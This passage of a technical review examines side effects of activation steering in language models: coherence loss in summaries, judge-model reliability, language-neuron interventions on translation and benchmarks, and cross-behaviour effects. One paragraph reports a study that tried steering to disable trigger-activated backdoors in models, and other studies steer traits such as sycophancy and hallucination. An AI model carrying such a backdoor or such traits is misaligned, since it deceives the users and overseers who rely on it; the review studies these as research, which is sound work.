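Later studies found larger losses when they compared steering with prompting. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting baselines. These averages combine behaviours that suit steering, such as personality traits, with ones that don't, such as imitating public figures, so they are a poor guide to the loss for any one behaviour.

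### Steering summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) ran one of the broadest tests of steering on free writing. They steered 13 Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They tried to control the summaries' topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability.

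Braun and colleagues computed most of their vectors as differences of means over 100 pairs of contrasting texts. They added the vectors in the middle-to-late layers at 11 strengths from −5 to 5, usually testing each setting on 250 documents. They measured perplexity, Distinct-2, ROUGE and BERTScore, and used separate classifiers for the target properties.

Steering changed the topic, sentiment and readability of summaries as intended, but toxicity was much harder to induce. On Llama 8B, toxicity appeared only at strengths of 2 or more, when the quality of the summaries was already deteriorating badly. On Llama 1B, strong steering towards toxicity produced one swear word over and over.

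Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage. The model first invents facts that fit the target, then starts repeating itself at higher strengths. In one example, a news article reported that the airline Finnair had been criticised for wrongly claiming that it did not fly over Ukraine. Llama 1B, steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, wrote in its summary that people had praised the airline for reassuring its passengers. The summary is fluent and on topic, so a repetition count would not detect the error.

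To find out how often this happens, they checked 25 summaries per setting by hand for contradictions of the source. On Llama 1B, the unsteered model produced 4 contradictions. Sentiment steering raised this to 10 at −1.5 and 9 at +1.5. Readability steering raised it to 7 and 5 at the same strengths. On Llama 8B, sentiment steering raised the count from 1 to 3 and 4. The samples are too small to establish most of these differences individually, but all of them are increases. It would be useful to know whether the checker could tell which summaries came from a steered model, because a reader who expects invented details may look harder for them.

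GPT-5-mini also graded summaries from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the source and for fluency. The table shows some of the results for readability steering.

| Strength | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (judge) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Fluency (judge) | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
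| BERTScore | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Braun and colleagues say the serious damage occurs at strengths beyond 2 in either direction. The judge's grades suggest it starts earlier, since fluency fell by more than a quarter at 1.5 and by more than half at 2. Fluency also fell faster than faithfulness here, so invented facts are not always the first problem to appear.

Across all 11 strengths, the correlation between Distinct-2 and the judge's fluency grade is 0.98. Both are averages that fall as steering gets stronger, so the correlation doesn't show that Distinct-2 can identify the bad summaries at a given strength.

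Some of these measures also pick up the target effect. Simple language uses a smaller vocabulary, so it is more repetitive. With steering towards simpler language at a strength of 0.5, Distinct-2 fell from 0.93 to 0.88 while the judge's fluency grade rose from 0.98 to 0.99. A cheerful summary will overlap less with a neutral reference even if it is accurate and well written.

### Prompting, steering and both

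Braun and colleagues compared steering with adding an instruction to the prompt, such as one to emphasise positive outcomes. Prompting had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries. This differs from the result for Stickland and colleagues' system prompts, probably because asking for a cheerful summary doesn't trigger refusals.

On Llama 1B, news summaries written with a neutral prompt and no steering had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. Prompting the model for a positive summary raised this to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. Steering therefore had a larger effect than prompting only at the higher strength, where the risk to quality is greater. On larger models, the two methods were about equally effective.

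Combining prompting with steering gave the most control. On Gemma 12B, a prompt plus steering at a strength of 0.5 in either direction moved sentiment to about +0.5 or −0.5. Steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to do the same. But at the same strength, the combination can damage the text more than steering alone. For topic control on a small Qwen model, it reduced overlap with the reference summaries further, especially at strengths beyond 1. The combination still gives a better trade-off because it needs less steering to reach the same effect.

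In another experiment, Braun and colleagues did not steer tokens whose hidden states already lay further towards the target than the average positive training example. On Gemma 4B at a strength of 1, this reduced the damage but also weakened the target effect. They suggest that steering earlier tokens had often biased the text enough already, so further steering mainly pushed the hidden states outside their usual range. This fits Zhu and Zhu's finding that steering a single token can keep much of the control, but the differences Braun and colleagues measured were often no larger than the reported spread.

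### Coherence that benchmarks don't predict

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, directly tested whether standard checks can reveal a collapse in written answers. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards and away from six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeatist "loser" persona. For each trait, they generated 200 answers by pairing 20 questions with ten system prompts, and repeated this five times. GPT-4.1-mini graded each answer's trait expression and coherence from 0 to 100.

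Coherence fell as steering got stronger, whether the vector amplified or suppressed a trait, but it fell sooner and more steeply with amplification. MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the written answers had become incoherent. Scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows checkable instructions, declined modestly, and only after coherence had begun to drop sharply.

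Perplexity did not reliably signal a loss of coherence either. Izawa and colleagues measured it by having the unsteered model score the steered text. On Qwen, perplexity worsened by similar amounts in both steering directions, but the change in coherence differed between them. On Llama, perplexity followed the loss of coherence more closely. This weakens the case for treating low, stable perplexity as a sign of strong coherence, as *Angular Steering* does.

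A simpler explanation for the flat MMLU scores may be that steering started too late to change many answers. Izawa and colleagues describe steering only the response tokens, which would not change an answer that begins with the chosen letter. The hallucination vector did change MMLU scores, so steering must have affected some answers, but the choice of tokens may still partly explain the gap between MMLU and coherence. When Sprejer and colleagues made steered models reason in writing before answering MMLU questions, accuracy and coherence fell together.

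*Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion on a different task. The researchers tried to use steering to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. They warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage to written answers.

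Izawa and colleagues suspected that the damage came from steering the residual stream, which carries information about much more than the trait. They looked for the attention heads whose outputs contributed most to the trait direction and found three in each model, all in one layer. Switching off these heads in Qwen sharply reduced the traits it was prompted to show, without reducing coherence.

They then compared steering these heads with steering the residual stream, using the average trait score each method could reach with a coherence score of at least 80. For humour on Qwen, this was 17.8 for the residual stream after the MLP and 60.7 for the three heads. The heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. Steering the heads did worse at amplifying hallucination on Llama, scoring 38.5 compared with 56.3 for the residual stream after attention. So the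 choice of where to steer can prevent much of the loss in coherence, but the three heads are not the best place for every trait.

### Checking the judge

These comparisons depend on how the judge scores coherence. Izawa and colleagues instruct the judge to give 0 to text that is not valid English, 50 to text that makes some sense but rambles, and 100 to an answer that shows clear understanding and contains no hallucinations. The instructions also say that a completely incorrect answer can still score 100, so it is unclear how a judge should grade a fluent answer built on an invented fact, the kind of error Braun and colleagues found in steered summaries.

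To validate the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, three people compared pairs of answers and chose the more coherent one. Their choices matched its scores 91.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But each pair contained one answer scored above 80 and one scored between 10 and 30. Even with such wide gaps, agreement was only 80% for the evil and loser personas. The test shows that the judge can separate good answers from very bad ones, but not that it can separate a 75 from an 85, which matters because the comparison of steering sites used a cutoff of 80.

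A judge model and a human can also agree on which answer is better but disagree about how bad the worse one is. Luikham used the same judge model, and a human rater scored the flawed answers about half as high as the judge did. A cutoff of 80 on this judge's scores may therefore admit answers that a person would reject. These comparisons don't test whether judge models agree with each other, which would require a second model to grade the same answers.

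A judge may also mistake the target style for poor quality. The less coherent answers often contained words in all capitals and few line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas. The capitals might be a symptom of collapse, or just how an over-excited persona writes. In one of Izawa and colleagues' examples, Qwen was prompted to be funny, without steering, and wrote a joke-filled answer about recycling. The judge gave it 78.3 for coherence, just below the cutoff. Some of the jokes made little sense, so the low score may be fair, but steering did not cause it.

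The human comparison doesn't show whether the judge marks down the style itself, because both answers in each coherence pair expressed the trait strongly. It shows only that the judge can recognise a collapse in coherence within a style. A better check would be to prompt the unsteered model to answer in the target style, then compare the judge's scores for those answers with its scores for plain unsteered answers. If the styled answers score lower even though human readers find them equally coherent, the difference is an estimate of the judge's bias.

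Length could distort the grades too. Strong steering towards compassion made Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's answers almost three times as long. On Qwen3.6-27B, however, Herbster and colleagues found that the steered answers were far shorter than the unsteered model's answers under a compassionate prompt, which averaged several hundred tokens. A judge that gave longer answers higher grades would therefore make steering look better on Llama and worse on Qwen. Researchers could test for this by padding some answers with harmless repetition, shortening others without losing content, and having the judge regrade them.

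## One intervention measured on language modelling, classification and translation

When two studies of side effects disagree, the cause may be a difference in the test, the model, the steering vector or the steering strength. Rahmanisa and colleagues removed much of this uncertainty by running one intervention, at one setting, on next-token prediction, multiple-choice questions and translation. The results still varied widely. Amplifying one model's French neurons raised its score for translating into French by almost 25 points under one prompt and lowered it by 1.4 points under another.

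### Finding and amplifying language neurons

The experiments covered three model families in two sizes each: Qwen2.5 (0.5B and 7B), trained mainly on Chinese and English; Gemma2 (2B and 9B), mainly on English; and SeaLLMs-v3 (1.5B and 7B), mainly on Southeast Asian languages. The 18 languages included some with little training text, such as Quechua and Haitian Creole.

To find the neurons for each language, Rahmanisa and colleagues ran about 30,000 words per language through each model. The text came from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in about 200 languages. They recorded how often each neuron's output was above zero and computed an entropy score:

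LAPE = −Σ p′_k log p′_k

Here p′_k is how often the neuron is active on language k, divided by the sum of those frequencies over all the languages. A low score means that the activity is concentrated in a few languages. In an invented case with three languages, a neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and 3% each of English and Thai tokens scores 0.37. One that is active on 60% of the tokens in all three scores 1.10, the maximum. They kept neurons that scored in the lowest 1% and were also often active. The resulting sets differ greatly in size, with 30 English neurons and 1,085 Tamil ones in Qwen2.5-7B.

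This method has no multiplier α. It averages each French neuron's value within each French sentence, then holds the neuron at the highest of those averages while the model runs.

They chose this setting by comparing six options on the three smallest models, using prompts such as "Madrid is the capital city of". An option succeeded when steering made the answer in the target language more probable relative to the answer in the prompt's language. The highest average succeeded 92% of the time, the median 91%, and the highest value the neuron reached on the test prompt 74%.

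This is a lenient test, because any shift counts. In one example, intervening on French neurons moved the first token of "Espagne" from about 160th place to about 40th, but the most probable answer was still "Spain". The test also doesn't measure damage to the output. All the results below therefore come from one strong setting that was chosen without weighing its benefits against its side effects, and a weaker setting might have had smaller side effects.

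### Own-language and other-language neurons

Rahmanisa and colleagues ran each test in two ways, amplifying either the neurons for the test's language (own-language) or those for a different language (other-language).

Intervening on a language's own neurons modestly lowered perplexity on FLORES text in most languages, while intervening on another language's neurons tended to raise it. Similarity between languages did not reliably predict the effect. French neurons could lower perplexity on English text, but neurons for Indonesian and Malay, which are closely related, did not lower perplexity on each other's text.

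The fall in perplexity is partly the target effect, because French neurons make French words more probable, which lowers perplexity on French text. The recorded neuron values also came from another part of FLORES, so they may suit the style of FLORES sentences as well as the language.

The multiple-choice tests were XCOPA, where the model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects; XWinograd, where it decides which of two things a pronoun refers to; and INCLUDE, a set of four-option exam questions about regional knowledge. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

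| Model | XCOPA, own | XCOPA, other | XWinograd, own | XWinograd, other | INCLUDE, own | INCLUDE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.04 | −1.69 | +0.17 | −3.38 | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.22 | −5.98 | −0.03 | −7.19 | +0.26 | −0.17 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.07 | −1.43 | +0.15 | −3.38 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Gemma2-9B | +0.13 | −2.24 | +0.29 | −5.46 | +0.87 | −0.77 |
| SeaLLMs-1.5B | −0.18 | −3.18 | −0.76 | −6.83 | +1.02 | +0.54 |
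| SeaLLMs-7B | −0.44 | −5.49 | +1.27 | −6.71 | +0.38 | −0.11 |

Intervening on own-language neurons had almost no effect on average. The paper mentions gains of up to 10%, but that figure is the best result from many combinations of model, language and test, and some of the tests are small. The French part of XWinograd, for example, has only 83 questions, so one answer changes accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

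Intervening on other-language neurons clearly lowered accuracy on XCOPA and XWinograd. Rahmanisa and colleagues observe that accuracy on XWinograd fell more in larger models, but those models also started further above chance, which is 50%. The unsteered Qwen2.5-7B averaged 77.1% over the six languages, so its fall of 7.19 points is 27% of its margin above chance. Across all six models, the fall is between 25% and 30% of each model's margin, so by this measure the small models lost about as much as the large ones.

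On XCOPA, the share ranges from 19% for Gemma2-9B to 46% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B therefore loses more points on XWinograd but falls further relative to chance on XCOPA.

### Translating with and without a named language

For translation, the models worked from English into each of the other 17 languages, using own-language neurons. A clear prompt named the target language ("Translate from English to French"). A vague one said only "Translate from English into the target language". These are the BLEU scores for SeaLLMs-7B translating into French:

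| | Unsteered | French neurons amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Vague prompt | 0.32 | 25.01 |
| Clear prompt | 30.47 | 29.11 |

With the vague prompt, steering raised the translation score substantially, but asking for French without steering raised it more, to 30.47. Steering recovered 82% of the benefit of naming the language, and it lowered the score slightly when the prompt already named French.

The other models follow the same pattern. The table shows the average change in BLEU across the 16 languages with results for both prompts.

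| Model | Vague prompt | Clear prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +8.6 | +0.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | +1.8 | −0.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | +1.4 | −1.2 |
| SeaLLMs-1.5B | +6.4 | −0.2 |
| SeaLLMs-7B | +10.1 | −0.6 |

Steering raised Gemma2-9B's French score under the vague prompt from 0.57 to 4.54, but the unsteered model scored 41.90 when the prompt named French.

In seven exceptions, not counting pairs where both scores are below 2, the steered model with the vague prompt outscored the unsteered model with the clear prompt. Three are on Qwen2.5-7B, for French (28.15 against 27.24), Indonesian (25.01 against 21.29) and Vietnamese (26.00 against 23.58). The other four are on SeaLLMs-1.5B, for French, Italian, Portuguese and Russian.

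The SeaLLMs-1.5B cases are doubtful because the paper gives two different scores for the unsteered model with a clear prompt. For French, one is 18.23 and the other is 23.58, which comes from a comparison with a different set of neurons. Steering with the vague prompt scored 19.82, which beats only the first. The same is true of the other three languages. The Qwen2.5-7B cases have no such conflict, and for Vietnamese, steering with the clear prompt did better still, at 28.31. Steering can therefore sometimes improve a translation that the model can already produce, but it can also make one worse. With the clear prompt, it lowered Gemma2-9B's Vietnamese score from 32.65 to 26.70.

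The results also depend heavily on how the neurons are selected. In SeaLLMs-1.5B, selecting neurons by entropy gave 897 French neurons, while selecting every neuron whose activation was positive on all the French sentences gave 17,814. Amplifying the larger set cut the French score from 23.58 to 0.16. That set was both less specific to French and about 20 times as large, so either difference could have caused the drop.

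### How BLEU combines language and accuracy

BLEU counts word sequences that the output shares with a reference translation. If p_n is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, then

BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where b is at most 1 and penalises output that is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "Le chat dort sur le canapé rouge" (the cat is sleeping on the red sofa).

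| Output | What is different | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Le chat dort sur le canapé vert | The sofa is green | 81 |
| Le chat dort sur le divan rouge | Another word for sofa | 64 |
| The cat is sleeping on the red sofa | Correct, but in English | 0 |

The mistranslation scores higher than the correct paraphrase because its changed word comes at the end, where it breaks fewer word sequences. Such accidents partly average out over hundreds of sentences, but the effect of language does not.

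Researchers usually add up the matches over the whole test set before computing the shares. Suppose a fraction q of the outputs are in French and the rest are in other languages. The wrong-language outputs add to the total number of sequences but contribute almost no matches, so each p_n shrinks by a factor of about q. So does BLEU:

BLEU ≈ q × (BLEU of the outputs in French)

SeaLLMs-7B's score of 25.01 could therefore mean that 82% of its outputs were in French and as good as those from the clear prompt, since 0.82 × 30.47 is 25.0. It could also mean that every output was in French but translated less well. Running a language detector on the outputs and scoring only the French ones would show which explanation is right.

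The vague prompt also gives an uneven baseline, because it doesn't specify which language an unsteered model should use. In the published sample, Qwen2.5-0.5B responded in Russian. This probably explains why its unsteered score with the vague prompt was 5.22 for Russian and no higher than 0.65 for any other language. Amplifying its Russian neurons lowered the Russian score to 4.28. Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.75 for French without steering, so it may often have responded in French.

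Some scores are too low to interpret. Rahmanisa and colleagues count Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili among the languages where steering improved scores under the vague prompt, but none of these scores reached 2. All six models also scored below 3 for Chinese with a clear prompt, which is implausible for Qwen. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a scoring program that splits text at spaces would treat a whole phrase as one word and find hardly any matches. This may have lowered the Chinese and Japanese scores.

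### Scoring meaning separately

Learned metrics avoid some of these problems. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes COMET, in which a multilingual network encodes the source sentence, the output and the reference, and a second network predicts the rating a person would give. COMET should penalize a correct paraphrase much less than BLEU does. But because the encoder works across languages, a correct translation into the wrong language might still score well, so a study of steering also needs a language detector.

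Two steering studies from 2026 use both kinds of measure. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) treated choosing the language and preserving the meaning as separate subtasks. To find the attention heads responsible for each, they gave models five corrupted example translations, which were either correct but in a mixture of languages or in the right language but unrelated to the source sentences. They then restored one head's normal output at a time and measured how much the probability of the right next token recovered.

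The heads that helped the model write in the right language were mostly not the ones that helped it preserve meaning. The model therefore separates these two abilities, at least roughly, although BLEU doesn't score them separately. In Gemma-3-12B, steering about 1% of the heads from each group produced translations comparable to those from a clear instruction, even though the steered model's prompt didn't mention translation or name a language. Lasnier and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU and with MetricX-24, a learned metric that agrees closely with human ratings. They also describe an earlier attempt by another team, whose vectors reduced wrong-language output but didn't improve the translations.

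*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) reports language detection, COMET and a version of BLEU that doesn't depend on the script. It used sparse autoencoders to steer LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B towards either the prompt's own language or a different one. On LLaMA, own-language steering worked better the later the layer, while steering towards a different language worked best around layers 13 to 15. On Gemma, own-language steering worked better at earlier layers. Comparing the two kinds of steering at a single layer could therefore make one look better just because of the layer chosen. The headline gains are relative to publicly available autoencoders, so they show which autoencoder steers better but provide little information about damage relative to the unsteered model.

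### Carrying skills over from English

If language neurons held a model's ability in a language, amplifying them might help the model apply skills learned in English to that language. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. The researchers trained the models on English examples of a task, then tested them in other languages while overwriting the neurons for the test language. This corresponds to the own-language condition above.

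One task was XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Setting Llama's entropy-selected neurons to their average value on Wikipedia text changed accuracy from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu. No setting on either model raised accuracy by more than 0.6 points, and some lowered it by far more. Training only the language neurons didn't help either. Mondal and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that these neurons also help solve the task, so overwriting them destroys information the model needs.

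The second task was XQuAD, where the model answers a question about a passage. The size of the measured drop depended heavily on the metric. With the average-value setting on Llama, the share of Chinese answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 56% to 10%, but F1, which gives credit for partial overlap, fell only from 77.5 to 62.8. The model apparently still produced much of the right answer, but no longer in the expected form.

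Mondal and colleagues also set the neurons to zero, which raised perplexity sharply. They report that task performance did not fall to match, but that depends on the task and on how the neurons were chosen. With entropy-selected neurons, accuracy on XNLI fell by at most 1.5 points, while exact matches on XQuAD fell by between 9 and 33 points across all six combinations of model and language. Zeroing neurons chosen by a second method caused much less damage.

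### Moving hidden states towards English

Another approach leaves individual neurons alone and maps whole hidden states from one language to another. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, introduced a method of this kind called INCLINE. (This is not the team that analysed GPT-6 Astra's edit.) They took 500 pairs of sentences, such as Portuguese sentences and their English translations, and at each layer fitted a matrix W that turns the hidden state at the end of the Portuguese sentence into its English counterpart. When the model runs, INCLINE changes only the last input token:

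h′ = h + αWh

With α tuned for each language and task, the intervention raised the average accuracy of BLOOMZ-7B1-MT, a multilingual open-weight model, from 74.96% to 79.92% on the story-completion test XStoryCloze. It also raised the model's BLEU score on FLORES translation from 46.09 to 48.19.

One of the comparison methods had a much more uneven effect. Wang and colleagues adapted the attention-head method from *Inference-Time Intervention* to favour English over other languages. The method looked nearly harmless on four of the five classification tasks, where accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points. But accuracy on XWinograd fell by 8.8 points, and BLEU on FLORES fell from 46.09 to 2.85.

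That collapse may depend on how Wang and colleagues applied the method. They say it steered every token after the instruction, whereas INCLINE steers only one. Sun and Moens (2026), in *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion*, built their own version that changed a single input token. It averaged 38.23 on FLORES across four models, close to the 38.45 without steering. The number of steered tokens can't fully explain the collapse, though, because another of Wang and colleagues' comparison methods also steered many tokens and slightly improved translation.

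Sun and Moens propose Centroid Intervention Fusion (CIF), which replaces INCLINE's separate matrices for each language with a shared one. CIF takes the change that each language's matrix makes, discards up to two outlying languages, and averages the rest. Sun and Moens tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, BLOOMZ-7B1-MT, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. With α tuned for each model and task, CIF beat the unsteered average on all eight benchmarks, by 1.1 points on the commonsense test XCSR to 5.1 points on XWinograd. BLEU rose by 2.5 on FLORES and 3.1 on WMT23, another translation test. The prompts for both translation tests asked for English, so the choice of output language should account for much less of these gains than it did with the vague prompts above.

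Within a single language, CIF can score higher than INCLINE on reasoning but lower on generation. For Chinese, it scored 10.88 points higher on XCSR but 3.21 BLEU lower on FLORES. Sun and Moens suggest that the shared matrix loses Chinese-specific information that translation needs. These scores compare two steering methods, so they don't show whether CIF made Chinese translation worse than it was without steering.

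The seven non-English languages with reported XCSR scores gained between 3.9 and 12.3 points over INCLINE, but the average gain on that benchmark was only 1.59 points. The remaining languages, mostly European, must therefore have lost an average of about 6 points.

CIF's results across steering strengths are more informative because they allow a comparison with the unsteered models. The table shows averages over the four models at fixed strengths, using F1 for the first two tasks and BLEU for the others.

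| Task | Unsteered | α = −1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 53.2 | 55.5 | 55.6 | 55.2 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 54.5 |
| XNLI | 56.1 | 52.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 56.7 | 53.4 | 53.2 |
| WMT23 | 39.6 | 32.4 | 33.7 | 40.5 | 41.0 | 42.2 | 38.6 |
| FLORES | 38.5 | 28.5 | 37.8 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 37.6 | 37.9 |

Translation scores vary by about 10 BLEU and XCOPA scores by only about 1 point. A team that chose α using XCOPA could pick −1, which would leave the XCOPA score almost unchanged but lower the FLORES score by 10 BLEU.

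XCOPA scores improved whether the intervention moved the hidden states towards English or away from it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gain comes from making them more like English. The intervention may have a less specific effect, such as reducing a model's tendency to choose the same letter. On XWinograd, the unsteered Qwen and LLaMA models had F1 scores of 30 and 31. If F1 is an average over the two options, a model that always picked the same one would score about 33. Nearly all of CIF's average gain on XWinograd came from Mistral, which rose from 47.4 to 67.5. Intervening with a random matrix of the same size would show whether any disturbance can produce such gains.

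### Why the tasks respond differently

Researchers have tested some explanations for these differences, while others are only inferences from the results.

The evidence is most direct for the effect of matching the intervention to the input's language. On Qwen2.5-7B, XWinograd accuracy fell by 0.03 points when the intervention used neurons for the input's language and by 7.19 points when it used neurons for another language. But the intervention was probably also stronger in the second case. French neurons are already active on French text, so holding them at a high value changes them less than it would on Russian text, where they are mostly inactive. Rahmanisa and colleagues did not match the two conditions on the size of this change, so the language mismatch may not explain all of the drop in accuracy.

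The translation experiments did, in effect, test headroom. Only the prompt differed between the vague and clear conditions, and the large gain vanished when the prompt made clear to the unsteered model which language to use. For the multiple-choice tasks, the evidence is the earlier comparison with chance. Headroom can't explain everything, because accuracy on INCLUDE had plenty of room to fall. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 58% on it, against 25% for guessing, yet intervening on other-language neurons lowered its accuracy by only 0.17 points.

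The way each task turns probabilities into a score may explain that result, although nobody tested this here. Suppose two answers have log-probabilities of −12 and −14, and steering lowers both by 8. Perplexity on either text rises sharply, but the first answer is still more probable, so the multiple-choice score stays the same. The paper doesn't describe how it scored the answers. If it compared letters on INCLUDE and full sentences on XCOPA and XWinograd, other-language neurons would have been more likely to disturb the scores on the last two, because these neurons make words in the test language less probable.

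Errors can also build up in translation, as in other long answers. The XQuAD results fit this explanation, but the method that ruined BLOOMZ's translations raised accuracy on written maths problems from 39.35% to 40.50%. The comparison is weak because the maths test used a different model, but it suggests that length alone does not explain the collapse.

Unlike the other tasks, translation requires the model to carry nearly every detail of its input into the output. In one published sample, Qwen2.5-0.5B was asked to translate a sentence about Stanford scientists and a new diagnostic tool into Malay. The unsteered translation was poor but mentioned Stanford and an innovation in diagnosis. With the Malay neurons amplified, the model wrote about pupils at a school in Jakarta. This output was better as Malay than as a translation, so a fluency score could easily have missed the problem.

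Luo and colleagues found that steering queries reroutes attention. Such rerouting could cause this kind of loss by drawing attention away from the source sentence. Lasnier and colleagues showed that switching off the heads they had identified harms translation much more than switching off random ones. No one has tested whether amplifying language neurons disturbs those heads. Comparing how much they attend to the source sentence with and without steering would test this directly.

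## Unintended changes in other behaviours

A steered model's perplexity and its scores on exams such as MMLU can stay the same while its behaviour towards users changes. If a user writes "Book me a flight", the model might ask where to, guess a destination, or explain that it can't make bookings. All three replies can be fluent, and none depends on the knowledge that MMLU tests, so steering could replace one with another without changing either measure. Steering could likewise change how often the model agrees with a user's mistake, adds a warning or refuses to help. Researchers can find such changes only by testing for each behaviour directly.

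### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues tested steering vectors for 67 behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, giving examples, showing empathy and declining risky requests, on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it to every token at one middle layer. They kept only the vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour, which left 52 on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen.

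They tested each vector at five strengths, within a range where answers did not become too repetitive and their perplexity under the unsteered model rose by at most 20%. The top of that range varied by vector, from 0.008 to 0.06 of the typical hidden state's length on Gemma-3-4B, 0.02 to 0.1 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.3 to 0.8 on Qwen. Every side effect in the results therefore occurred at a strength that had passed a perplexity check, except those of three Gemma-3-4B vectors that later turned out to exceed their limits.

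At each steering strength α, the model answered 96 prompts four times each. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores against α. They averaged the slopes over the prompts and multiplied the average by the width of α's range to get the side effect. If a score rises by 10 points per unit of α, and α runs from −0.02 to 0.02, the side effect is 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 points. The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

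On Gemma-3-4B, the matrix has 3,432 pairs to test. Even if steering had no side effects, about 172 of them would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. Ong and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the significant results are false positives. After the correction, 1,124 pairs (33%) remained significant, of which perhaps 56 are false positives. The share was 49% on Gemma-3-12B and 50% on Qwen. Across the three models, steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others.

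The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. The largest effect on Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model show more initiative, meaning it volunteered suggestions. In a small control experiment, steering in random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points.

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. At one end the model explains at length, gives examples and takes initiative, and at the other it answers tersely. The scoring rules alone don't create the 64%, since the leading pattern in unsteered answers explained only 9–10% of the variance. Some behaviours do seem to exclude each other by definition. For example, a model that answers only what the user asked can't also volunteer extras. But pairs of behaviours that rarely occurred together in unsteered answers were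 no more common among the significant effects than among all pairs. About half of the significant effects remained mostly intact after Ong and colleagues removed the 64% pattern.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (March 2026) reports a similar effect in a larger model, where five vectors for supposedly different traits all mainly changed how independently the model acted.

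### Opposite effects in the two directions

Similar vectors might seem likely to have similar effects. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The side effects of steering are not symmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so its sign can't correctly predict the direction of both effects.

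An invented example with two-number hidden states shows how adding one behaviour's vector can increase a second behaviour, while adding the second behaviour's vector decreases the first. Let the thoroughness vector be (1, 0) and the uncertainty vector (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine of 0.6. The direction that later layers use to measure a behaviour can differ from the vector that produces it. Suppose they measure thoroughness as the dot product of the hidden state with (1, −1), and uncertainty as its dot product with (0.5, 1). Adding the thoroughness vector then raises thoroughness by 1 and uncertainty by 0.5. Adding the uncertainty vector raises uncertainty by 1.1 but changes thoroughness by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

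Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. Most of these results held up when Ong and colleagues retested them as pairs, including all 39 on Gemma-3-4B. Asymmetry is only part of the problem with cosine similarity, which predicted the size of side effects poorly even though most pairs had matching signs. For behaviours left out of the fit, cosine similarity explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance on the three models. The best of several adjusted versions explained 23%.

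### Forecasts made before steering

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method resembles the two-number example. They trained a linear probe r_j to estimate the judge's score for behaviour j from hidden states four or five layers after the steered one. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts those later hidden states from the ones at the steered layer. The forecast for steering with vector v_i is then

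predicted side effect on j = (W v_i) · r_j

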